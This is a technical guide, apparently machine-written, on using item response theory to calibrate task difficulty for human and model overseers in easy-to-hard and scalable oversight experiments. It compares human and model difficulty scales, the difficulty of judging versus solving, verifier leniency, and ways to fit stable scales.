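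Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Each model had scores on at least four benchmarks, which gave the overlap needed to link the benchmarks. To fix the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 as released in March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

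One check on the scale uses data from outside the index. The evaluation organization METR estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time people need. Capability on the joint scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the index captures something general about models, and it supports the index's main use, tracking progress over many years.

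The evidence for its order of benchmarks is weaker. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Relative to the other benchmarks, programming was easier for Claude models than for Gemini models, much like mechanics and electricity in the example above. Ho and colleagues also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet scored well on them. These benchmarks would form the hard end of a transfer test.

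Training a model on a benchmark that is low on this scale and testing it on one that is high may not isolate the effect of difficulty, because the two benchmarks can also differ in subject and format. For example, VPCT tests physical reasoning about pictures, while FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder set of mathematics problems. Subject and format are easier to hold constant within one benchmark, but the index gives no difficulty for individual questions. Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks don't publish results for single questions, and they see a question-level version as a promising next step.

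*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a community collection of evaluation results in a common format, includes a small item response analysis. It fits a single ability to question-level results from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), JudgeBench (judging other models' answers) and Wordle Arena (a word game). The word-game items came out hardest and most varied, but this ordering depends on the assumption that one ability covers all three tasks.

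### What a transfer test can reuse

The most useful output of these projects is their tables of answers. For metabench, Kipnis and colleagues gathered over 152 million public responses from 6,875 models to individual questions, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their SQuAD data and code. *Every Eval Ever* adds more recent results. A designer can use such a table to estimate question difficulties without running any models.

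Researchers can fit item response models with free software. The Python package py-irt uses variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution of the unknown abilities and difficulties with a simpler one that is quick to fit, even for a very large table. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) treats this as standard practice. Lalor, Wu and Yu used mirt, a package for the statistical language R that can also fit several abilities at once.

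A designer could also sort questions into difficulty bins using the fitted models that Hofmann and colleagues released for all six benchmarks. The questions that all 102 reference models failed are tied as the hardest, so a designer would need answers from stronger models to rank them. The 858 metabench questions are a poorer choice, because Kipnis and colleagues removed the easiest questions at the start, and a transfer experiment needs those for training.

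A large table can also contain fewer independent respondents than it seems to. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of one another, and Kipnis and colleagues compare the extreme case to testing "several batches of clones". Standard errors that treat every model as an independent respondent will be too small. Hofmann and colleagues kept only pretrained models for this reason, which reduced a leaderboard with thousands of entries to 102.

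Apart from the crowd workers' answers from 2016, all of these tables record which items models got right and wrong. A designer who reuses the model results gets a scale of difficulty for models, which may not match difficulty for a human overseer.

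## Decide whose difficulty to measure: people's or models'

An item's difficulty depends on who answers it, so the designer of a transfer test has to choose the respondents before fitting an item response model. The realistic choices are people, a weak model that stands in for people, and the thousands of models whose answers are already public. The evidence so far suggests that these respondents often differ in which items they find harder, so the designer can't choose between them on cost alone.

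### The case for each pool

The supervisors are people, so the most direct scale comes from people like them. With a scale calibrated on physics teachers, the experimenter can see roughly which items are beyond the teacher's ability and draw the line between easy and hard there. Whether the teacher can mark an answer she could not have produced is a separate question. A human scale also stays accurate for longer, because today's items will probably be easier for next year's models but will be about as hard as before for next year's teachers.

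Measuring difficulty for people is expensive, especially for hard items, which need able respondents. "People" is also too broad a category. Most existing human data comes from students taking exams, and a question that is hard for fourth graders may be trivial for their teacher.

Measuring difficulty for a weak model is much cheaper than measuring it for people. In weak-to-strong experiments, a small model is the supervisor, so its own failures are the relevant ones to measure. The experimenter can also estimate its chance of success on each question by asking it repeatedly. The case for using a model is weaker when it has to represent a person, because it then needs to fail on the same items as the person, not just equally often.

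Kordi and colleagues argue for measuring difficulty with many models, because the system in training is itself a model and human ratings are coarse, hard to collect at scale and sometimes wrong about what models can do. For each of six datasets, they fitted a Rasch model to the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The estimates were fine enough to sort each dataset into ten difficulty bins, where most earlier studies had used two or three. The scale also worked for two Qwen3 models whose answers were not used in the fitting. Both became less accurate as the bins got harder.

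Difficulty for models is the right scale for asking whether training on what models find easy helps with what they find hard. That is a reasonable question about machine learning, but it doesn't address how hard the tasks are for the supervisor.

### Model difficulty and human labels

Kordi and colleagues compared their scale with the usual proxies for human difficulty, such as grade level, expert ratings and length. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the items in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when the orders are opposite.

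| Dataset | Human label | Rank correlation with model difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Question length | 0.42 |
| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) | Answer length | −0.28 |

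Most of the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. On ARC, a set of school science questions with unusually rich labels, model difficulty was only weakly related to grade level, experts' ratings and the type of thinking a question requires. Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things hard.

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in harder mathematics. Thirty-five models answered 2,000 questions from the DeepMath dataset, which rates its questions on a scale that the mathematics-competition community uses. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.34 with both Rasch difficulty and the models' plain error rate.

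A correlation of 0.34 is too weak for sorting items into bins. Suppose the two kinds of difficulty follow a joint normal distribution, and an experimenter picks the third of items that are hardest for models. About 48% of them would also be in the hardest third for people, compared with 33% by chance, and about 20% would be in the *easiest* third for people. In an oversight experiment, the supervisor could have handled that fifth of the "hard" set herself.

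### Are the labels to blame?

These correlations could be low because grade level and length are poor measures of human difficulty. Grade level reflects when schools teach a topic, not how many pupils get a particular question wrong. For example, one question from Kordi and colleagues is labelled high-school level but falls in the hardest tenth for models. It asks for the minimum sample size for an opinion poll with a given margin of error. The formula gives 1,536.64, which has to be rounded up, and the ten options include both 1,536 and 1,537. Many high-school students would presumably pick the wrong one too.

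Length is an even worse label. The length of a worked solution depends partly on who wrote it, and the length of the right option in a multiple-choice test has no obvious connection with difficulty for people or models. The MATH figures have a further problem because the leaderboard uses only problems from the hardest of the dataset's five levels. These problems vary less in human difficulty than the full dataset does, and a narrow range usually lowers a correlation.

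A poor label puts a cap on the correlation it can show. If the label's errors have nothing to do with model difficulty, then roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times r_{\text{label}},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between model difficulty and real human difficulty, and $r_{\text{label}}$ is the correlation between the label and real human difficulty. Suppose people and models agree closely, with a true correlation of 0.8, but grade level correlates with pupils' actual results at only 0.4. The observed correlation would be 0.32. An excellent label and a true correlation of 0.32 would produce the same number, so studies based on labels can't tell close agreement from a wide gap.

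Some mismatches arise even when the grade label looks reasonable. Another question in the models' hardest tenth is labeled third grade and asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got it wrong. Kordi and colleagues found no systematic mislabeling of answers in samples from the hardest bins, though a faulty answer key could explain an individual case like this. In GSM8K, they found five mislabeled answers, less than 4% of the hardest bin.

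### Asking people which item is harder

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *Easy2Hard-Bench*, a benchmark of six datasets with a difficulty score for every item. They derived the scores for three of the datasets from leaderboard models' answers and checked them against the judgments of 50 undergraduate and graduate students. Each student chose the harder item in ten pairs from each dataset. Five students judged each pair, and the majority decided.

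The paper gives the size of the check as 100 problems per dataset in one place and 100 pairs in another. The second figure matches ten different questionnaires with ten pairs each.

| Dataset | Pairs on which model difficulty matched the majority |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 94.2% |
| ARC (school science) | 73.7% |
| Winogrande (common sense about pronouns) | 73.4% |

Guessing would give 50%, so these figures look much better than the correlations above. But several choices in the design raised them:

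- Ding and colleagues searched for a subset of the leaderboard models whose ranking of the items came as close as possible to the human verdicts. Some of the agreement is therefore built in.
- They used only pairs in which the models' average accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points, and then left out pairs whose estimated difficulties were too close to separate. Close pairs are where disagreement is most likely.
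- They told the students that they did not need to solve the problems and could go by intuition. The students were estimating how hard an item would be for someone with a 12th-grade education, which can differ from how often such people fail it.

Some of the students also complained that the science and common-sense pairs were hard to compare. The 94% for word problems is still impressive, and it fits the fairly high correlation with reasoning steps that Kordi and colleagues found on the same dataset. The difficulty of grade-school arithmetic depends largely on how many steps a problem takes. People can see this at a glance, and extra steps make problems harder for models too.

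### Comparing models with real test takers

Results from people who took a test avoid the problem of bad labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used four tests whose difficulties had been measured in student trials. They gave the same questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers.

| Test | Items | Rank correlation between model and student difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved | The same, among the hardest third for students |
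|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% | 32.2% |

More than 300 medical students answered each licensing question, so chance error in a question's pass rate is under 3 percentage points. Noise on the human side can't explain a correlation of 0.13. (The SAT data is coarser, with only easy, medium and hard.)

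The difficulty estimates from models are less reliable, because the models were too strong for the medical test. For three quarters of its questions, at least 90% of the 21 models (19, 20 or 21 of them) answered correctly. Rasch difficulty here depends only on the number of correct answers, so these questions share at most three difficulty values, and one model's mistake is enough to move a question from one value to the next. This must lower the correlation, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Cambridge test had the fewest questions that nearly all models solved and still had a lower correlation than SAT mathematics.

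The disagreement was also lopsided, because models solved many questions that students found hard but rarely failed questions that students found easy. Among the third of questions that were easiest for students, the share that most models failed was between 0% and 1.3%. Strange failures like the rolling ball were therefore rare, at least on these tests.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, looked at models one at a time. They recorded the probability that each of 18 models gave to the right option on 549 reading, history and economics questions from a US national assessment and 504 Cambridge reading questions. They then correlated these probabilities with the share of test takers who answered correctly. The correlation was highest on the easiest group of Cambridge questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56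 across models. It was lower on most other groups and negative on some fourth-grade history questions, where models tended to give the right option a higher probability on the questions that children found harder. These results are a best case, because they had adjusted each model's overall confidence to fit the same human data.

So the gap between people and models is real on these exams, and bad labels don't explain it. Its size is less certain, because one comparison used a small pool of mostly strong models and the other did not pool the models. A better test would give questions with known human results to a large pool that includes many weak models.

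Questions for such a test exist in the other half of Easy2Hard-Bench, which uses human results on 3,975 competition mathematics problems, 7,663 programming problems and 76,763 chess puzzles. The mathematics scores need care because different students sat different contests. Ding and colleagues assume that contestants at a given level are equally able from year to year, and they relate the levels to each other using a community rating of each contest's difficulty.

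When Ding and colleagues tested six leading 2024 models on the benchmark, accuracy generally fell from the easy third of a dataset to the hard third, including in the datasets with human-based scores. Human difficulty can therefore be a rough guide to model difficulty over a wide range. But average accuracy over hundreds of items can fall steadily even when the human and model difficulty rankings of individual items match poorly.

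### A shared machine view of difficulty

A large enough pool of models might rank items by difficulty much as people do if each model fails in its own way, because those failures could average out. But if the models share failures that people don't, adding models only gives a more precise estimate of the models' own difficulty ranking.

Li, Chen and colleagues report a "machine consensus" in models' opinions of question difficulty. They showed each model a question with its correct answer and asked how difficult students would find it. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the students' results. On average, a single model's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with student difficulty. Better problem-solving did not reliably raise this correlation, since GPT-5 averaged 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44.

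Models can agree about what students find hard without failing on the same questions. The evidence on whether they fail on the same ones is mixed. The Qwen3 result suggests a common order of difficulty that extends to models outside the pool, but the comparison of 20 models in the previous section found one dominant pattern on some benchmarks and none on others. The models' failures matched student difficulty no better than their opinions did. Rasch difficulties from the 21 models also had an average correlation of 0.28 with student difficulty across the four tests.

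The choice of models can also matter. When *RIDE* used only the 11 Qwen models in its pool, the correlation with the competition ratings fell from 0.34 to 0.28. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of respondents, though models from one family may also share more weaknesses. The competition ratings themselves may not come entirely from people, because some datasets have language models assign ratings by the competition standard.

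### Can a weak model stand in for a person?

Säuberli and colleagues tested models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that size had no clear effect on how well a model's confidence tracked human difficulty. A pool of weaker models would find fewer exam questions trivial than a strong pool does, but the study gives no sign that weaker models make their mistakes on the questions people get wrong.

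Telling a strong model to act like a weak student doesn't work either. When Li, Chen and colleagues tried this, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's accuracy on the medical exam, for example, fell only from 94.6% to 93.9%.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, found a similar problem with simulated people. They gave a model 1,300 detailed personal profiles, matched to the Korean adult population by age, education, region and sex, and asked how well each person could do various things on a computer or phone. Among real people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86.3% gave the lowest answer to every computer question, but the model did so for none of the matching profiles. The survey measured self-reported ability, so it is only indirect evidence about tests, but a simulated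 pool without the least able people would be a poor model of a supervisor's limits.

### Match the pool to the supervisor

The designer should first decide which supervisor's limits the experiment is meant to represent, then calibrate difficulty on similar respondents. For the physics teacher, that means other physics teachers or, failing that, exam results from the most similar group available. If a small model supplies the labels, its own success rates are the right measure. A pool of many models suits questions about how models learn, where no particular supervisor is involved.

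The designer should then also report item difficulty for a second pool. If the experiment is about human supervisors, this pool should consist of models about as strong as the one being trained. More than two thirds of the medical questions that students found hardest were ones that nearly every model could already solve. If the hard set is made up of such questions, the model starts close to its ceiling, and the Supervision Gap Recovered becomes a ratio of two tiny gains. Checking the items on a model scale reveals this problem before anyone pays for training.

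An experiment that starts from a model scale needs to check that its hard items are also hard for the supervisor, because some may be easy. Whichever scale the experiment starts from, the report should give the rank correlation between the human and model scales and the share of the hard set that is hard on both. Those shared items are the most useful for testing oversight, because the supervisor struggles with them and the model still has room to improve.

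## Separate the difficulty of solving from the difficulty of judging

The physics teacher supervises by marking answers, so her limits depend on how hard an answer is to judge. Nearly all published difficulty scales instead measure how often people or models can solve the question. The teacher may be able to check an answer she could never have found, and she may accept a wrong answer to a question she finds trivial. If an experimenter separates easy from hard by solving difficulty, some of the "easy" training labels will be unreliable, and the teacher could have marked some of the "hard" test items correctly herself.

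### Building a judging scale

To measure judging difficulty, the experimenter needs a different response table, in which the respondents are overseers. Each item is a question paired with one answer, and the overseer judges whether that answer is correct without seeing the answer key. A right verdict counts as a correct response.

In this invented example, the teacher's ability is 0 for both solving and judging. Solving difficulty comes from the Rasch model, and judging difficulty comes from the 3PL model with a discrimination of 1 and a guessing floor of 0.5.

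| Question | Answer to judge | She solves it | Solving difficulty | Her verdict is right | Judging difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect these eight resistors to give exactly 47 ohms | A correct circuit diagram | 10% | 2.20 | 95% | −2.20 |
| Name a solid that conducts electricity well at room temperature | Vanadium dioxide | 99% | −4.60 | 55% | 2.20 |
| Name a solid that conducts electricity well at room temperature | Glass | 99% | −4.60 | 99% | −3.89 |

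Finding the circuit takes a long search, but checking it takes a few lines of arithmetic. For the second question she would just write "copper". Vanadium dioxide is harder to judge, because it conducts well only above about 68 °C and few teachers would know that. Her 55% is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10, so she is barely better than a coin toss, and a curve value of 0.10 puts the item 2.20 logits above her ability. (The two difficulty columns are on separate scales, so their numbers can't be compared.)

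Questions with many acceptable answers are a good place to look for items like vanadium dioxide. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that a solver needs only one acceptable answer, while a judge may have to deal with answers close to the boundary between right and wrong. But having many acceptable answers doesn't by itself make a question hard to judge, since a question that asks for any odd number has infinitely many and anyone can check them.

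Glass and vanadium dioxide are answers to the same question but can differ in how hard they are to judge, so judging difficulty depends on both the question and the answer. This complicates a transfer experiment that sorts questions into difficulty bins. A reasonable fix is to average each question's judging difficulty over the answers that the system in training gives, since the overseer will have to mark those.

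The experimenter also needs wrong answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the judge scores 210 short answers against checklists. The answers were constructed so that the correct verdict on every point is known in advance, but planted errors may differ from the ones a system makes by itself. Natural errors are more relevant but take more work to collect, because an expert has to find them.

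The guessing floor raises the number of overseers a judging scale needs. When an overseer's ability equals the item's difficulty, her verdict carries 0.083 units of information, compared with 0.25 for a Rasch item, which has no guessing floor. The experimenter therefore needs three times as many overseers for the same precision, and more than nine times as many if their ability is two logits below the item's difficulty.

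One way to reduce guessing is to ask the overseer what is wrong with the answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, separately records "right-reason hits", where the overseer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the criterion the recommendation violated. An overseer that rejects everything would score few of these.

### Accepting correct answers and catching wrong ones

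A floor of 0.5 assumes that an overseer who can't tell whether an answer is correct will accept or reject it with equal probability. Some overseers accept whatever they can't fault, which makes them right about every correct answer and wrong about every convincing mistake. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, so it helps to look separately at how often an overseer accepts correct answers and how often she catches wrong ones.

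*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for 15 language models on 12 benchmarks, with 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions. Every model attempted every problem 64 times, and a problem's difficulty was the average pass rate across models. The same models then acted as verifiers, judging up to eight answers per problem from each model, half of them correct where possible.

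As problems got harder, the verifiers accepted a smaller share of the correct answers, across model families and in all three subject areas. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend with difficulty.

This is probably because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, their own solution is more likely to be wrong, so they reject a correct answer that disagrees with it. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake.

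Catching wrong answers depended much more on which model wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make arithmetic mistakes. A strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently to the wrong result.

Two models that Zhou and colleagues tested are an important exception. They reason at length before giving a verdict, and they also caught more wrong answers on easier problems. This may be partly because strong writers rarely fail easy problems, so the wrong answers come mostly from weak writers, whose mistakes are easier to catch. But the other verifiers judged a similar mix of answers without showing the trend, so long reasoning probably makes a difference. The claim that difficulty affects only the acceptance of correct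 answers is therefore weakest for the kind of model people would now choose as a verifier.

Even so, one judging scale is probably too few. A model with two numbers for each overseer, skill $\theta$ and leniency $\lambda$, would handle both rates:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \begin{cases}\theta+\lambda-b & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ \theta-\lambda-b & \text{if the answer is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

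Here $P$ is the chance of a right verdict. If a correct answer and a wrong answer both have $b=0$, an overseer with a skill of 1 and no leniency judges each of them correctly 73% of the time. With the same skill and a leniency of 1.5, she accepts the correct answer 92% of the time but catches the wrong one only 38% of the time.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks like spotting a faint light, makes a similar separation. It converts the two rates to positions on a bell curve and measures skill as the distance between them. *Beyond Accuracy* gives the example of an overseer that rejects 99% of flawed recommendations and also 58% of sound ones. By this measure, that overseer is about as skilled as one that rejects 86% of flawed recommendations and 14% of sound ones.

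The formula can give values below 0.5, which is an advantage because overseers can do worse than a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues saw this on hard reasoning questions, some of which had three options. Suppose a verifier always picks a wrong option on three-option questions and rejects any answer that differs from its own. It rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong ones, because there are only two wrong options. With equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, it judges about 25% of them correctly.

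Fitting the formula to the verdicts can't show whether the overseers are lenient or the wrong answers are hard to spot. The predictions stay the same if every overseer's leniency and every correct answer's difficulty rise by one logit while every wrong answer's difficulty falls by one logit. An experimenter should therefore report the difficulty of correct and wrong answers on separate scales and not rank them together.

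For oversight, the scale for wrong answers is usually more important, because accepting a convincing mistake rewards the system for being convincing, whereas rejecting a correct answer wastes a training example. Suppose a system gets 20% of the hard questions right, and the overseer accepts 90% of its correct answers. If she catches 68% of the wrong ones, 41% of the answers she accepts are correct. If she catches only 17%, 21% are correct, which is barely better than the 20% she would get by accepting everything.

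### Whether judging is easier than solving

If judging were always easier than solving by about the same amount, a scale of solving difficulty would be enough, because it would put the items in the same order as a scale of judging difficulty. The reward-model approach to easy-to-hard generalization also relies on judging being easier than solving.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on difficult material. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions, and found 58% of the steps correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own solutions, and on nearly every problem it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

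Pandit and colleagues conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving. Their result shows that the models caught some of their own errors, but not that judging a step is easier than writing one. A model that approved every step it wrote would judge as many steps correctly as it had written correctly. Random guessing would average 50%, which is higher than the solving rate on any problem where fewer than half of the steps are right. Every step built on an earlier mistake was also marked wrong, so one mistake could lower the solving rate a lot.

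The 29 verifiers in the full test differed greatly in accuracy. With accuracy on correct steps and accuracy on wrong steps weighted equally, GPT-5 scored 86.5% and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%. Llama's two published summary scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones. Weaker verifiers generally approved almost everything.

A difference in tasks probably explains why this result seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, whose verifiers became *less* willing to accept correct answers as problems got harder. Most of the competition problems ask for a proof, so there is often no final answer to compare with the verifier's own, and a verifier that can't follow the argument has little basis for rejecting it. In one case, a fairly strong verifier accepted a solution that claimed a general result after proving it for a single input. The way verifiers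 fail on hard items may therefore depend on whether the answer is a number or an argument.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of task using 37 models. Models generally judged answers more accurately on tasks they solved more often, so solving difficulty is a fair guide to judging difficulty when comparing whole tasks. But Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems were easier to judge, relative to how hard they were to solve, than questions about science or general knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated digits, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as recalling it.

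That last point is debatable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares judging a fact to picking a name from a list, which people find easier than recalling the name unaided. The advantage can also reverse. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that language models are better at writing test oracles, which check whether a program behaves correctly, than at telling which oracles are correct. A scale of solving difficulty that covers several subjects could therefore put a Sudoku and a chemistry question at the same level even though one is far easier to mark.

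Within a single subject, Zhou and colleagues found that a verifier's solving ability predicted its judging accuracy best on medium-difficulty problems, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy leveled off at around 65% even as solving ability rose. On the easiest ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their judging accuracy differed by about 10 points. A transfer experiment uses the two ends of the difficulty scale, where the relationship is weakest.

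Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. This is a problem for any scale of judging difficulty, because an answer that is hard for one overseer to judge may be easy for another of equal overall skill. If a model has to stand in for a human overseer, it should at least come from a different family than the system in training. Otherwise it may miss errors that the system also misses but a person would catch.

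### Item response models of judges and graders

Researchers have already fitted item response models to language models that grade or rate text. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a judging scale. Its respondents are 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and its items are students' answers to science questions from two datasets. Each model assigns an answer one of five labels, such as "correct" or "contradictory", and succeeds if its label matches the expert's.

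Because students' answers to the same question can violate local independence, Cong and colleagues add a term to the Rasch model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i - b_j + u_{i,t(j)}.$$

The term $u_{i,t(j)}$ is how much better or worse grader $i$ does on answer $j$'s question than its overall ability predicts. A judging scale for oversight needs the same term because it will also have several answers to each question.

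To test whether the difficulties were stable, Cong and colleagues randomly split the graders into two halves and fitted the model to each half separately. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.79. By the standard correction for doubling the number of graders, the reliability with all 17 would be about 0.88, which is good enough to sort answers into a few difficulty bins. Difficulty was almost unrelated to the length of the student's answer, and was somewhat higher for answers further in meaning from the reference answer.

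In the hardest fifth of answers in one dataset, the most robust grader was right 16.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B was right 2.1% of the time. Random labels would be right 20% of the time. The graders' scores are low partly because their own mistakes decided which answers counted as hardest, and some of those answers may have the wrong expert label. The study's main limitation for oversight is that the graders' task was to compare each answer with a reference answer, which the teacher marking research physics doesn't have.

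Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use the graded response model, which extends the 2PL to ratings such as 1 to 5. A rating of at least $k$ has probability

$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})}}.$$

The usual symbols have different meanings here. The ability $\theta_j$ is the quality of the text being rated, and the "items" $p$ are four versions of the judge's instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ are the quality levels at which the judge moves up to the next rating. The model has no parameter for how hard a text is to judge.

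Choi and colleagues' check could still help select the overseers. It requires that a judge's measurements vary by no more than 10% across the four versions, and that at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates reflect real differences between texts. GPT-4o passed when rating the relevance of news summaries. All seven judges failed when rating whether a reply in a conversation was understandable, and none passed on every criterion. An overseer whose verdicts change with a typing error adds noise to every difficulty estimate, so it makes sense to run this check before calibration. Having overseers give marks out of five instead of a yes or no reduces the problem of guessing, and the thresholds are useful in that case too.

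Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used the third model to compare human and machine judges. They took 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and had 17 language models rate them too. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model separately to the human ratings and the language models' ratings. It explains a rating by the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and how hard it is to get a high rating on that criterion. They then measured the average distance between the actual ratings and the ones the Rasch model predicted, which they call residual hardness.

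Human and machine estimates of a summary's quality had a correlation of 0.37. Their estimates of residual hardness, across all 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, had a correlation of only 0.145. With only the three expert raters and the larger models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still just 0.09 for hardness. The gap between models and people also depended on the criterion. If a rating counts as hard when it is above the group's median hardness, 75% of consistency ratings were hard for models and 51% for people, compared with 35% and 57% of coherence ratings.

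If these figures carried over to oversight, models would be a poor substitute for people in calibrating a judging scale. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because Cong and colleagues warn that residual hardness is not a difficulty parameter. It mostly reflects disagreement among raters, so it would be low if eight people all made the same mistake. It is also an average over few human ratings, so chance alone would lower the correlation. The severity term is the part to reuse, since it plays the same role as leniency in the formula above.

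To build the teacher's own scale, the experimenter would need people to judge answers without a key, where the experimenter already knows which answers are right. None of these three studies collected such data, but the model from the short-answer study could be fitted to it by adding a leniency term. The answers should come from the system in training. As that system improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to catch, so the calibration goes out of date and the experimenter has to collect new answers and have overseers judge them again.

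## Fit the scale and check that it is stable

Fitting software returns a difficulty for every item, even when the results are too few or too repetitive to support an estimate. A transfer experiment needs difficulties that would be about the same if estimated from another pool of similar respondents. The steps for estimating them are the same whether the respondents solve questions or judge answers.

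### Assemble the response table

The table needs each respondent's result on each item, but many benchmarks publish only total scores. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rigorous science of AI evaluation depends on item-level data.

A designer without such data can collect a small table. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for 21 of the 25 benchmarks they studied in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. (A different Sun and colleagues trained reward models on easy problems.) They divided a public leaderboard into ten tiers by overall score, drew one model at random from each, and added one from the top and one from the bottom. Each of the twelve models answered every item between 4 and 32 times, so each cell of the table holds a success rate instead of a 1 or a 0.

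Repeated answers make each cell more precise but don't add independent respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. Suppose a physics item is unusually hard for one model because its training data left out a topic. Asking that model 32 times measures the gap more precisely but gives no information about other models.

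Before fitting, Sun and colleagues check that the table roughly follows the order that the Rasch model predicts. For each item, they take every pair of models and count how often the one with the higher overall score did worse. They also compare pairs of items within each model, and accept the table if both rates are at most 30%, a rule of thumb. The first rate was 4% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 26% on MedQA, a set of medical questions.

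### Remove near-copies of the same model

Exact duplicates are easy to find by comparing models' answers, but near-copies, such as fine-tuned versions of the same model, require a similarity cutoff. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) uses 114 models, chosen so that no two models' answers correlate at 0.8 or more.

Unrelated models also give correlated answers, because they all tend to fail the hard items. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, the results of two unrelated models of average ability will correlate at about 0.4. A fixed cutoff is therefore stricter on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty. It's fairer to correlate the models' residuals, which are their actual results minus the probabilities that the fitted item response model predicts.

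Sorting models by developer or base model doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), models with the same pretraining lineage shared errors 10.3 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, compared with 11.6 points for models with different lineages.

Related models matter because they reduce the effective number of respondents. Suppose $n$ models fall into families of $m$ models each, and the residuals of two family members on an item have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard formula from survey statistics is

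$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

The standard error of the difficulty is then roughly $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}\times 0.25}$ logits for an item that half the pool solves. Here are the results for 4,400 models in 100 families of 44.

| Correlation within a family | Effective number of models | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,400 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 830 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 0.14 |
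| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |

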